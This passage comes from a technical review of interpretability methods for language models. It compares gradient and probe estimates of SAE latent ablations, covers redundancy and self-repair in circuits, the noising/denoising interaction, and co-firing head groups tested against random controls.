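The first-order effect predicted the results of very small steering edits almost perfectly, while the probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The close match mostly confirms that the calculation was done correctly, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. The steering edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

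Ablating single latents is a harder test because the edit is as large as the latent's contribution. The researchers predicted the effect of each ablation on each prompt, once from the gradient and once from the probe. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Sign right, gradient | Sign right, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
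| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe does worse than chance because a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last token. The percentages therefore exaggerate how often it predicts an effect in the wrong direction. The average errors don't depend on this rule, and they are also lower for the gradient in every model.

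Reading only the last token was just part of the probe's problem. A probe that reads all the tokens would be a fairer comparison, and when Guo and colleagues averaged the scores over the prompt, the share of latents whose ablation the probe couldn't detect fell from 9–53% to at most 2%. But the new probes still implied changes several times larger than the first-order effect, and with a different sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

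All these interventions kept the part of the residual stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, explains that replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction also removes that part, so the measured result combines the effects of the edit and the removal.

The last experiment tested whether gradients help to choose latents. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers used each of six methods to pick a set of up to ten latents. They then ablated each set on prompts they hadn't used for the gradient-based choice. In all 28 cases, the gradient-based sets had a larger average effect than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient. In 24 cases, they also beat sets chosen by differences between class averages.

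The gradient-based sets had a larger effect than FDFI's in 23 of the 28 cases, but FDFI's sets had the larger average effect in Gemma-2-2B. Much of the gradient method's overall advantage came from Gemma-2-9B, and the interval that allows for variation between tasks runs from −0.18 to 1.44 standard deviations. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that gradients choose better sets than FDFI, even though FDFI uses only observational data. The comparison also favoured the gradient method because it picked the sets with the largest predicted effect, and success was measured by the size of the effect. A researcher who wants to change one behaviour without damaging others might prefer a different set.

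### Small samples, large edits and links between units

In the experiments, the median steering edit had over 99.9% of its length outside the directions in which the data varied. This isn't decisive, because each group contained at most 11 prompts, and 11 points can vary in at most 10 directions. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 entries at each token, so even a random direction would have about 99% of its length outside any 10 chosen directions. Guo and colleagues claim the figure only for the prompts they used.

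With millions of varied prompts, activations might well vary in every direction, and this form of the proof would no longer apply. But the data would still determine the output only at the activations that occur. A sufficiently flexible function could take any values between those points, so the researcher would need to assume something about how the real function behaves there.

The gradient, too, predicts the effects of large edits less accurately. When a steering edit was as large as a latent's maximum activation, the first-order effect still had the right sign in at least 93% of cases. At five times that size, it was off by more than half its own value for 65% to 74% of the latents that FDFI had selected. It also ranked latents less accurately as edits grew. With the smallest edits in the ranking test, it identified the candidate with the strongest response in all 28 cases. That fell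 to 16 cases when the edit equaled the maximum activation and 5 when it was five times as large, compared with about 3 expected from guessing.

The estimate can also be wrong when several latents are ablated at once. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, zeroing either of two sets of ten latents made "Italian" less likely, although the summed first-order effects had predicted it would become more likely.

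Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in such estimates to how later parts of the network respond to the edit. Curvature at the edited component was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that caused the error. Their correction adds half the second derivative times the square of the edit. In the x²/4 example, the gradient predicts a change of −2 when x goes from 2 to 0. The correction adds ½ × ½ × 4 = 1, which gives the true change of −1. The calculation takes about three times as long as a single backward pass, and very large edits have to be split into several steps. The estimate is unreliable when the correction is about as large as the estimate itself, so the size of the correction also serves as a warning.

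The experiments also measured effects on the model's answer, whereas a co-firing map usually suggests links between units. The same reasoning applies to a link from A to a later unit B if F is B's summed input instead of the answer's log-probability. But the figures above don't measure how badly co-firing statistics would predict such links. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether a latent with a large effect is necessary for a behaviour or the only mechanism behind it.

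### Assumptions that would permit the inference

Observational data can predict an intervention's effect if the researcher assumes more about the network or its activations. For this purpose, Joshi and colleagues recommend causal representation learning, the study of which variables can be recovered from activations and under which assumptions.

The simplest assumption is that the output is a linear function of the activations. The slope is then the same everywhere, so the curvature and covariance terms disappear. Regressing on all the activations at once, instead of on one latent's score, also accounts for the omitted variables. The regression can then predict the effect of any edit that is a linear combination of differences between recorded activations. In the (X, X) example, adding 1 to *both* units raises the output by 1 whatever the value of t. The effect of adding 1 to only one of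 them still can't be predicted from the data, even though the function is linear.

A second approach is to assume that the activations are Gaussian and vary in every direction, while letting the output depend on them nonlinearly. By Stein's lemma, a linear regression on all the activations then recovers the average gradient exactly, which is enough to find the average first-order effect of steering. A probe on a single latent can still misestimate this effect because it omits the other latents, even though the error from curvature is gone.

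Neither assumption seems safe for language models. Either one would make the curvature term zero, but its median size was 58% to 92% of the probe coefficient. These estimates are rough, since 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% to 84% of the time in simulations with sparse activations like those of SAE latents. Still, a term this large gives little reason to rely on either assumption.

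The x²/4 example suggests another case, in which the edit turns one natural activation into another. If the data include both, the researcher can compare the recorded outputs. But a residual stream has hundreds or thousands of entries at every token, so an ablation will rarely produce a state that exactly matches a recorded one.

### Latents that detect an input and latents that change the output

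A latent's activations show which inputs make it fire, but its effect on the output may be quite different. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these input and output roles separately in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, they multiplied its direction by the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. They then took the tokens that most strongly activate the latent and defined its input score as the share of them that appear in this list.

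The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers strongly amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found which of the listed tokens the model then ranked highest. The score is the increase in that token's probability, reduced slightly if the token's rank is low.

One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and also favoured that word, so its input score was 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate amplification didn't make the model write "primary", and strong amplification made it repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 favoured "hair" but had an input score of 0, because the tokens that most activated it weren't among those it favoured. Its output score was 0.81, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

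Among 100 randomly chosen latents from each layer, few scored highly on both measures. Latents in the first half of the network typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. In between, both scores tended to be low. The middle latents may still have an effect, because the output score only detects a latent that promotes its own list of tokens. A latent that changes what later attention heads do could matter a great deal and still score close to zero.

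Choosing latents by output score improved steering. Without filtering, generated texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the latent's list. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random filtering made no significant difference. Some of the improvement follows from the test's design, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on how much a latent promotes the same tokens.

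A separate benchmark, AxBench, also measures whether the text is fluent and follows instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier SAE results on this benchmark. Part of that improvement came from differences in the test setup, because their own latents scored higher than the published ones even without filtering. Compared with their unfiltered latents, the best filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in the other.

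Activation data can still help find latents that affect a model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, when told to answer incorrectly, will answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement. They ranked latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, but chance would give fewer than one.

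Ablating the 16 latents that best matched the probe's direction flipped about 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random latents. Tiwari and colleagues then chose 16 latents using both this match and how strongly each latent was active, again without using the model's gradients. Ablating these flipped 17.6% of the answers, more than the 13% for 16 latents that ranked highly on both the probe's direction and the gradient.

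This doesn't contradict the proof, which only rules out a guarantee that such predictions will be correct. The researchers also had evidence beyond activation data, because earlier interventions had shown that the probe's direction affects the model's answers.

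## Why can patching miss redundant units?

Interventions can miss units that activation data show clearly. Most patching experiments change one unit at a time, and if two units do the same job, changing either one alone may leave the output unchanged.

### Two small gates

Suppose units A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt. One network outputs the larger of the two values, which makes it an OR gate, and another outputs the smaller, which makes it an AND gate.

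In the OR gate, noising A gives max(0, 1) = 1, the same output as before. Noising B alone doesn't change the output either, but noising both lowers it to 0. In the corrupted run, restoring either unit is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. The AND gate has the reverse pattern. Noising either unit lowers the output to 0, but restoring only one in the corrupted run gives min(1, 0) = 0, so neither unit appears to matter.

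| Output | Drop from noising A or B alone | Drop from noising both | Rise from denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller of A and B (AND) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A + B (ADDER) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Noising one unit at a time therefore misses OR gates, and denoising misses AND gates. Both methods find the inputs to an ADDER, because each input has its own effect regardless of the other. The third row comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes circuits as combinations of these three gates.

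The gates were built into a tiny transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. In the OR version, the model's output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the sum of the two heads' outputs. This curve is flat from x = 2 down to x = 1, so EAP, which relies on the slope, found neither head when used for noising. ACDC, a greedy search that removes connections one by one and keeps each removal that does little damage, found only one head, because removing the first head it tried made the second indispensable. A different search order would have returned the other head, which is one reason two searches can return different circuits for the same behaviour.

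A circuit that contains only one of the copies also passes the usual test. If a researcher keeps A and noises everything outside the circuit, the output is still max(1, 0) = 1.

Chen and colleagues looked for gates in GPT-2 small by running each search in both directions, noising and denoising. They classed a connection as OR if they found it only by denoising, AND if they found it only by noising, and ADDER if they found it both ways. On the IOI task, the OR connections into a unit nearly always came from units with the same function, such as several induction heads (heads that continue a repeated sequence, as in the Dursley example). AND connections usually came from units with different functions.

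These classes depend on how many connections the researcher keeps. If she keeps far more from the noising search than from the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers to limit this problem, then tested the classes by removing one or two connections into the same unit. Removing one OR connection changed little, but this result is almost true by definition, since the noising search had not selected that connection. The AND result is better evidence, because removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one.

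On three tasks, removing a circuit found by searching in both directions damaged performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. But on average the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so testing only how well they reproduced it would not have revealed the missing connections.

### Parallel copies and dormant backups

The two units in the OR gate are parallel copies. They fire on the same inputs, so a search for co-firing units would find the pair that ablating one unit at a time misses.

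A different kind of redundancy leaves no trace in ordinary activations. Suppose a signal s is 1 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, and

A = s

B = max(0, s − A)

output = A + B

In the intact network A always equals s, so B, a dormant backup for A, is always 0. If a researcher sets A to 0 on a clean prompt, B becomes 1 and the output stays at 1.

Noising misses both units here. B replaces A if A is removed, and B's own activation is already 0, so removing either one alone has no effect. Denoising finds A but not B, whose activation is 0 on the clean prompt too. A co-firing search also misses B, because B doesn't fire while A is intact. To detect B, the researcher has to remove A first and then test B.

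In this example, a gradient would still distinguish B from an irrelevant unit, since raising B would raise the output. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. When they do, no score based on those three measurements can distinguish them.

Real units often fall between these two cases. An attention head produces an output at every token, so a backup head is rarely silent the way B is. It may have little effect on the answer until the main heads are removed, even though its activations are not small.

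### Self-repair in language models

The best-known backups are in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. In 2022, Wang and co-authors identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When Gong and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. After ablating the same three heads, Wang and co-authors found eight other heads with a noticeable direct effect on the answer, which they called backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and these backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

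McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar with whole attention layers while a model recalled facts. Ablating one layer increased the effect of another, which partly compensated for the loss. This surprised them because a model never undergoes such ablations in ordinary use, and spare capacity to handle them seems to waste parameters.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how common this self-repair is by testing individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. They compared each head's direct contribution to the logits with the change in the logits when they replaced the head's output with its output on another input. If a head adds 1 to a logit but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.4, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.6. Many heads in the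 later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating one of these heads still had a small effect. Single ablations would therefore tend to underestimate these heads rather than miss them.

Part of the repair comes from the rescaling step before the output. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream from a length of 10 to 9, rescaling makes every remaining contribution about 11% larger. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in late MLP blocks that counteract a head's contribution, and do so less when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

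Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one: the opposition is there all along, and ablation merely releases it. They studied four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to their value on a statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

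contribution = own effect + γ × λ

Most later units' contributions changed roughly in a straight line as the original signal changed, and lines fitted at three steps predicted the results at intermediate steps fairly well. If a unit had switched on only when the original signal failed, its contribution would have stayed level and then risen. Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Suppose a unit's own effect is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. It contributes −1 in the intact model, which counts against the right answer, and 0.5 at the neutral midpoint. A researcher who compared only these two points would think the unit had been recruited as a backup, although it followed the same rule throughout.

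Ahmad and colleagues selected the 52 units because their output weights strongly favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the units are not a fair sample of the network. They also tested the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. This suggests that some units described as backups are active in the intact model, where a co-firing map could include them, although it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere. The map still wouldn't show that such a unit opposes the units it fires with, or that it would support the behaviour after an ablation.

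### Overdetermination and broken chains

Philosophers have long debated similar cases. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the counterfactual theory of causation, under which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and both hit it. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the theory implies that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to parallel copies in a network. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise, they call it preemption, which corresponds to a dormant backup.

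Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the first unit in preemption but not its backup. This is true when the backup compensates only partly, as it did for most of the heads that Rushing and Nanda measured. When the backup compensates fully, as in the example with s, ablating the first unit doesn't change the output, so ablation misses both units.

An output can also depend on unit B, and B on unit A, without the output depending on A. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they duck, but they would also have survived if there had been no boulder. In a network, A may drive B, which drives the output, while A also drives a third unit that cancels B's effect. Ablating A then changes B but not the output.

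A search that keeps only units with an effect on the output can omit the steps that build up an important intermediate unit. Mueller found an example in a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included an SAE latent in layer 3 for the idea of "the next item", but nothing that fed into it. Mueller then repeated the search with that latent's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. This search found latents in the first layer for particular numbers, then latents for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

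A co-firing map usually suggests such links between units, so testing them only by their effect on the answer can reject a correct link. But keeping every local link makes the graph grow quickly. Mueller's new circuit also included latents for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than how the model counts.

Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several units push towards the same result, their effects usually add up, so patching one unit alone reveals its effect. A year later, Chen and colleagues found OR connections in GPT-2 small. This evidence is suggestive, but the model is small and the way they classify connections depends on a cut-off.

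### The interaction inside a patching score

A unit can be partly redundant, and the gap between noising and denoising measures how far its effect depends on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

where

interaction = clean output − denoised output − noised output + corrupted output

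For the attention head in the earlier Eiffel Tower example, denoising had an effect of 3.5 and noising had an effect of 1.5. The interaction is 4 − 0.5 − 2.5 − 3 = −2, which equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect. The interaction is −1 for either input to the OR gate, 1 for the AND gate, and 0 for the ADDER.

The natural indirect effect that noising measures therefore includes more than the unit's separate contribution. This is hard to avoid in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around every unit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around a unit its bypass. When a researcher noises the unit, the bypass still carries clean information, which later non-linear steps combine with the unit's noised output.

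The size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the unit and the bypass, and on how nonlinear the later computation is. Suppose the output is A × B, where A is the unit and B is the bypass, and changing the prompt moves A from 1 to 3 and B from 1 to 2. The interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, which equals the change in A (2) times the change in B (1). If A moved only from 1 to 2, the interaction would be 1. It would be zero if A or B stayed the same, or if the output were A + B.

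Similar prompts should therefore produce smaller interactions, and the experimental results matched this prediction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by noising effect and again by denoising effect. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the two names, but 0.509 when they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names fell to 0.15.

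The following figures are averages over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs with unrelated names, in units of the logit difference. A positive effect helps the model choose the right name.

| Head in GPT-2 small | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 (name mover) | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Layer 9, head 6 (name mover) | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| Layer 5, head 5 (induction head) | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
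| Layer 10, head 7 (works against the right name) | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

The first head ranks as the most helpful of all 144 by denoising, but only twelfth by noising. The second head, a name mover, falls from second place to 142nd, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that it harms the task. The induction head scores almost zero by denoising, even though it helps the model detect the repeated name. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring this head there has little effect.

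Choosing prompts with small interactions wouldn't solve the problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names, the two rankings agreed much better, but noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. Both prompts contained a repeated name, so noising the heads involved in detecting it had little effect.

Benchmarks can also make interactions look rarer than they are. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, the interactions were practically zero for every unit and input tested. A method could do well on these models and still miss redundant units in a trained model.

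A negative interaction suggests redundancy, but it doesn't identify the other units involved. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four had negative interactions, but three of them had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another backup, head 2 in layer 10, had an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the researchers ablated the name movers. A further head lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 after the same ablation. Finding these relationships requires ablating units together.

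### Joint ablation and its cost

In a joint ablation, the researcher removes several units in the same run and compares the damage with the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect is 1 for both the OR gate and the AND gate, but the separate effects add up to 0 for the OR gate and 2 for the AND gate. Joint damage greater than the sum is therefore a sign of redundancy, while smaller damage is a sign that the units depend on each other.

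Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both patterns among the early MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a date range with a later year. Ablating the second block alone lowered their measure by 0.374, and ablating the third alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so each block partly compensates for the loss of the other. But ablating the first and second blocks together lowered the measure by less than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the second relies on the first. An earlier study of this circuit had described the blocks mainly as a chain and had not tested combinations.

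*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of the attention heads behind sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), uses "redundant" differently, for pairs of heads whose joint effect is *smaller* than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating both heads in one pair changed the model's output by 0.004, while the separate effects added up to 0.019. The paper describes these heads as backups that can replace one another, but the numbers fit an AND gate or a chain better.

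A joint effect also depends on what else the researcher has removed. Ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. As a result, ablating every head in the model lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the circuit's 26 heads.

The main obstacle to testing units together is the number of possible sets. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, and 487,344 triples. There are about nine quadrillion sets of 11, the size needed to cover three name movers and eight backups. Testing only pairs can miss redundant units, because if three units are parallel copies, removing any two still changes nothing.

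Some searches avoid testing most of these combinations. Denoising finds parallel copies one at a time, and Mueller recommends a more general version that also injects high activations into inactive units. This could reveal a dormant backup like B in the earlier example, because setting B to 1 raises the output. However, the injected value may be one the unit never takes, or it may trigger an effect unrelated to the behaviour.

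Conditional co-ablation, proposed by Gong and colleagues, starts from a set of main units that are already known. It ablates each remaining unit twice, once with the main units present and once with them removed, and ranks the units by how much their effect grows from the first case to the second. With the three name movers as the main units, testing the other 141 heads takes 282 ablation runs per prompt, plus two reference runs.

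On the IOI task, a randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model and 50% for guessing. Gong and colleagues also started from other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. With these sets, the backups ranked no better than chance, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the recovered heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, which is good evidence that these heads compensate for the missing name movers.

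The 94% partly reflects agreement between similar procedures. Wang and co-authors chose the eight documented backups by checking which heads had a direct effect after the name movers were ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that several of the eight hardly respond to that ablation. Their measurements aren't directly comparable with those of Gong and colleagues, who zeroed the heads and measured changes in the whole output distribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from another prompt and measured the logit difference. Even so, the list of backups used as the reference is less certain than a reader might assume from the 94% score.

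Co-firing data can help researchers choose which units to ablate together. Parallel copies respond to the same inputs, so a cluster of units that fire together is a reasonable set to remove at once. If the damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects, the researcher needs to test smaller sets within the cluster, because it may also contain units that merely share a cause with the important ones. A cluster of six units has only 63 non-empty subsets. Co-firing can also supply a starting point for conditional co-ablation. In the OR gate, A's own ablation effect does not mark it as a main unit, but removing A raises the effect of removing B from 0 to 1.

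A cluster doesn't help find a dormant backup. If A sometimes failed in ordinary use, B would fire on exactly the inputs where A did not, and a co-firing search would classify the two as unrelated or mutually exclusive. If A never failed, B would never fire in the recordings. Recording the network again with A ablated would show B firing, but those data would come from an intervention, and B would still have to be ablated to test whether its firing affects the output.

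Choosing heads by their visible behavior can leave out important units too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) picked the five heads in each model that behaved most clearly like induction heads on repeated text. Ablating all five removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition, depending on the model. Other parts of the network must have supplied the rest.

### Does a unit belong to the mechanism if losing it changes nothing?

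One could object that a unit is not part of the mechanism if removing it changes nothing, however often it fires. This rule would keep circuits small, and most of the units it excludes are probably irrelevant. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews older studies in which researchers removed many of a model's attention heads with little loss of performance.

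The rule gives an absurd result for parallel copies. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so neither would belong to the mechanism, even though the output disappears when both are removed. The pruning results don't justify the rule, because a network with ten copies of a unit can lose any nine of them and still work. Those results show that a small set of heads is enough for the tasks tested, but not that the discarded heads contributed nothing before pruning.

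The objection is more reasonable for a dormant backup. In the example with s, B doesn't help produce the intact network's output, so an explanation of how the network handles that prompt can leave it out. But a reader relying on that explanation would wrongly expect removing A to stop the behaviour. Someone who wants to delete a capability from a model, or to know whether an edit will last, needs an explanation that includes B.

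Mueller argues that the units missed by single ablations may not be a random sample. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds. This is his reply to a weaker form of the objection, that missing a few units is acceptable when there are so many to search.

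## What happened when co-firing groups were ablated?

Two studies grouped units in language models by co-firing and then ablated each group as a whole. One grouped attention heads and the other grouped SAE latents.

### Grouping attention heads

Xu (2026) studied three open language models in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, which use all their weights on every token. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sets how much each expert contributes for each token. Only about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

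Xu used two batches of 2,000 texts, one synthetic and one natural. The synthetic batch tested induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. In each text, Xu recorded the heads at a single token position and looked at the model's next-token prediction.

A head has no obvious "on" state, so Xu measured how focused its attention was by the largest share it gave to any one token. A head counted as on when this share was above its own median for the batch, so every head was on for half of the texts. The measure doesn't account for what the head writes to the residual stream, so a head that attends sharply to one token but adds almost nothing still counts as on.

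Xu then fitted the same kind of Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues used for SAE latents, and ran a clustering algorithm that divided the heads into 4 to 12 groups by the strength of their couplings. To choose the number of groups, Xu compared the results with labels from the earlier *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which describe where each head tends to attend, such as the first token, the previous token or the current one. From each chosen clustering, Xu picked one group to ablate, favouring groups with shared labels, strong internal couplings and a moderate size.

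The labels come from attention patterns, not ablations, so this choice didn't directly favour groups whose removal does damage. But Xu ablated only the most promising group in each clustering, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary co-firing group would matter.

The clusters matched the labels only loosely. The adjusted Rand index is 0 for the match expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. The best score was 0.35, for Pythia on natural text, and the other dense clusterings scored about 0.2. Mutual information, a simpler pairwise statistic, matched the labels about twice as well as the Ising couplings in the dense models. The clusters also depended heavily on the text. The index was at most 0.15 when Xu compared a model's clusterings on synthetic and natural text.

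### The five ablations

Xu ablated a head by zeroing its output before the layer mixes its heads' outputs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that mistakenly zeroed a slice of the attention block's final output instead, where every entry can contain contributions from all the heads. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured by this code correlated at only 0.06 with the effects of removing the heads correctly, and the two methods identified entirely different heads as the five most important.

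For each group, Xu also ablated five random sets with the same number of heads. These are matched random controls, and they show how much damage to expect from removing that many heads. The comparison takes the form of a z-score:

z = (effect of the group − average effect of the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

Xu calculated z-scores for loss, accuracy and the correct token's logit. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, so a higher loss is worse. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the correct token ranks first. To pass, an ablation had to raise the loss and lower both accuracy and the logit. At least one z-score also had to be clearly outside the range of the controls, and at most one control could raise the loss as much as the group did.

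| Model and text | Group | Loss change, group | Loss change, controls | Logit change, group | z for loss / accuracy / logit | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 heads in the first layer | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 | 1.8 / −2.0 / −2.7 | Pass |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 heads in 7 layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 | 2.1 / −1.2 / −2.1 | Weak pass |
| OLMo, natural | 10 heads in the first 2 layers | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 | 36.4 / −50.6 / −50.9 | Pass |
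| Pythia, natural | 9 heads in the first 4 layers | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 | 2.0 / −9.9 / −52.5 | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural (texts used to find the group) | 22 heads in 8 layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 | −5.6 / −0.2 / −3.0 | Fail |

The natural-text OLMo group gives the best evidence that a co-firing group can matter. Removing it lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4% and raised the loss by 1.44, while all five controls slightly lowered the loss. Removing the natural-text Pythia group lowered accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% but hardly changed the loss.

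### How much five controls can show

Five controls give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation in the z-score's denominator, so even a z-score of 50 is imprecise. Even if the controls follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The OLMo group from natural text has a loss z-score of 36 largely because its controls happened to be very similar to one another. With the standard deviation from the OLMo synthetic test (0.69), the same effect would have a z-score of about 2.3. Xu makes the same point and recommends looking at effect size as well.

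The small z-scores are weaker evidence than they seem because the mean and standard deviation are estimated from only five controls. If we account for that uncertainty and assume the controls are normally distributed, a z-score of 1.83 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.085, and 2.05 to about 0.07. Neither synthetic result would pass the usual 0.05 threshold on loss alone.

Huang used a method that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If k out of B random controls do at least as much damage as the group, then

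p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With five controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, even if ablating the group does far more damage than ablating any control. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, plus 1,000 sets matched to the chosen heads by layer. Ablating the chosen heads did more damage than ablating any of these sets, so p was 0.001 for both comparisons.

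Huang's controls needed no extra computation because each was an average of single-head effects Huang had already measured. Xu removed whole sets of heads at once, and the effect of removing a set is not the sum of its single-head effects, so every control needed its own run. Still, 20 or 50 runs per group would have been practical. In OLMo's first layer, only 11 heads are outside the group, and they form 462 possible sets of five.

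The controls for the Pythia synthetic group have another problem. The group's seven layers contain 56 heads, 31 of them outside the group. If the controls excluded the group's own heads, as Xu's protocol requires, each removed 25 of those 31. Any two controls would then share at least 19 heads, so their spread would reflect variation in only a few heads.

### Were the controls from the same layers?

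Removing heads from the first layers tends to damage all later computation. In Huang's experiment, four of the five heads with the largest effects on a copying task were in GPT-2 small's first two layers. If a group consists of early heads and its control heads come from anywhere in the model, the comparison may show only that early layers matter.

For the two synthetic tests, Xu says the controls came from the same layers as the ablated group. For natural text, Xu gives only the size of the control sets, and the general protocol draws controls from all heads outside the group, so these controls were probably not matched by layer. All 10 heads in the ablated group are from the first two layers, but a random set of 10 heads from the rest of OLMo would contain, on average, about one head from those layers.

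Matching the control heads by layer might not have changed the conclusion. In Huang's experiment, the chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412 on the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. But that experiment used a different model and task. The OLMo synthetic test gives more reason for concern, because removing five random heads from the first layer raised the loss by an average of 0.60. Even 20 controls from OLMo's first two layers would make the natural-text result much stronger.

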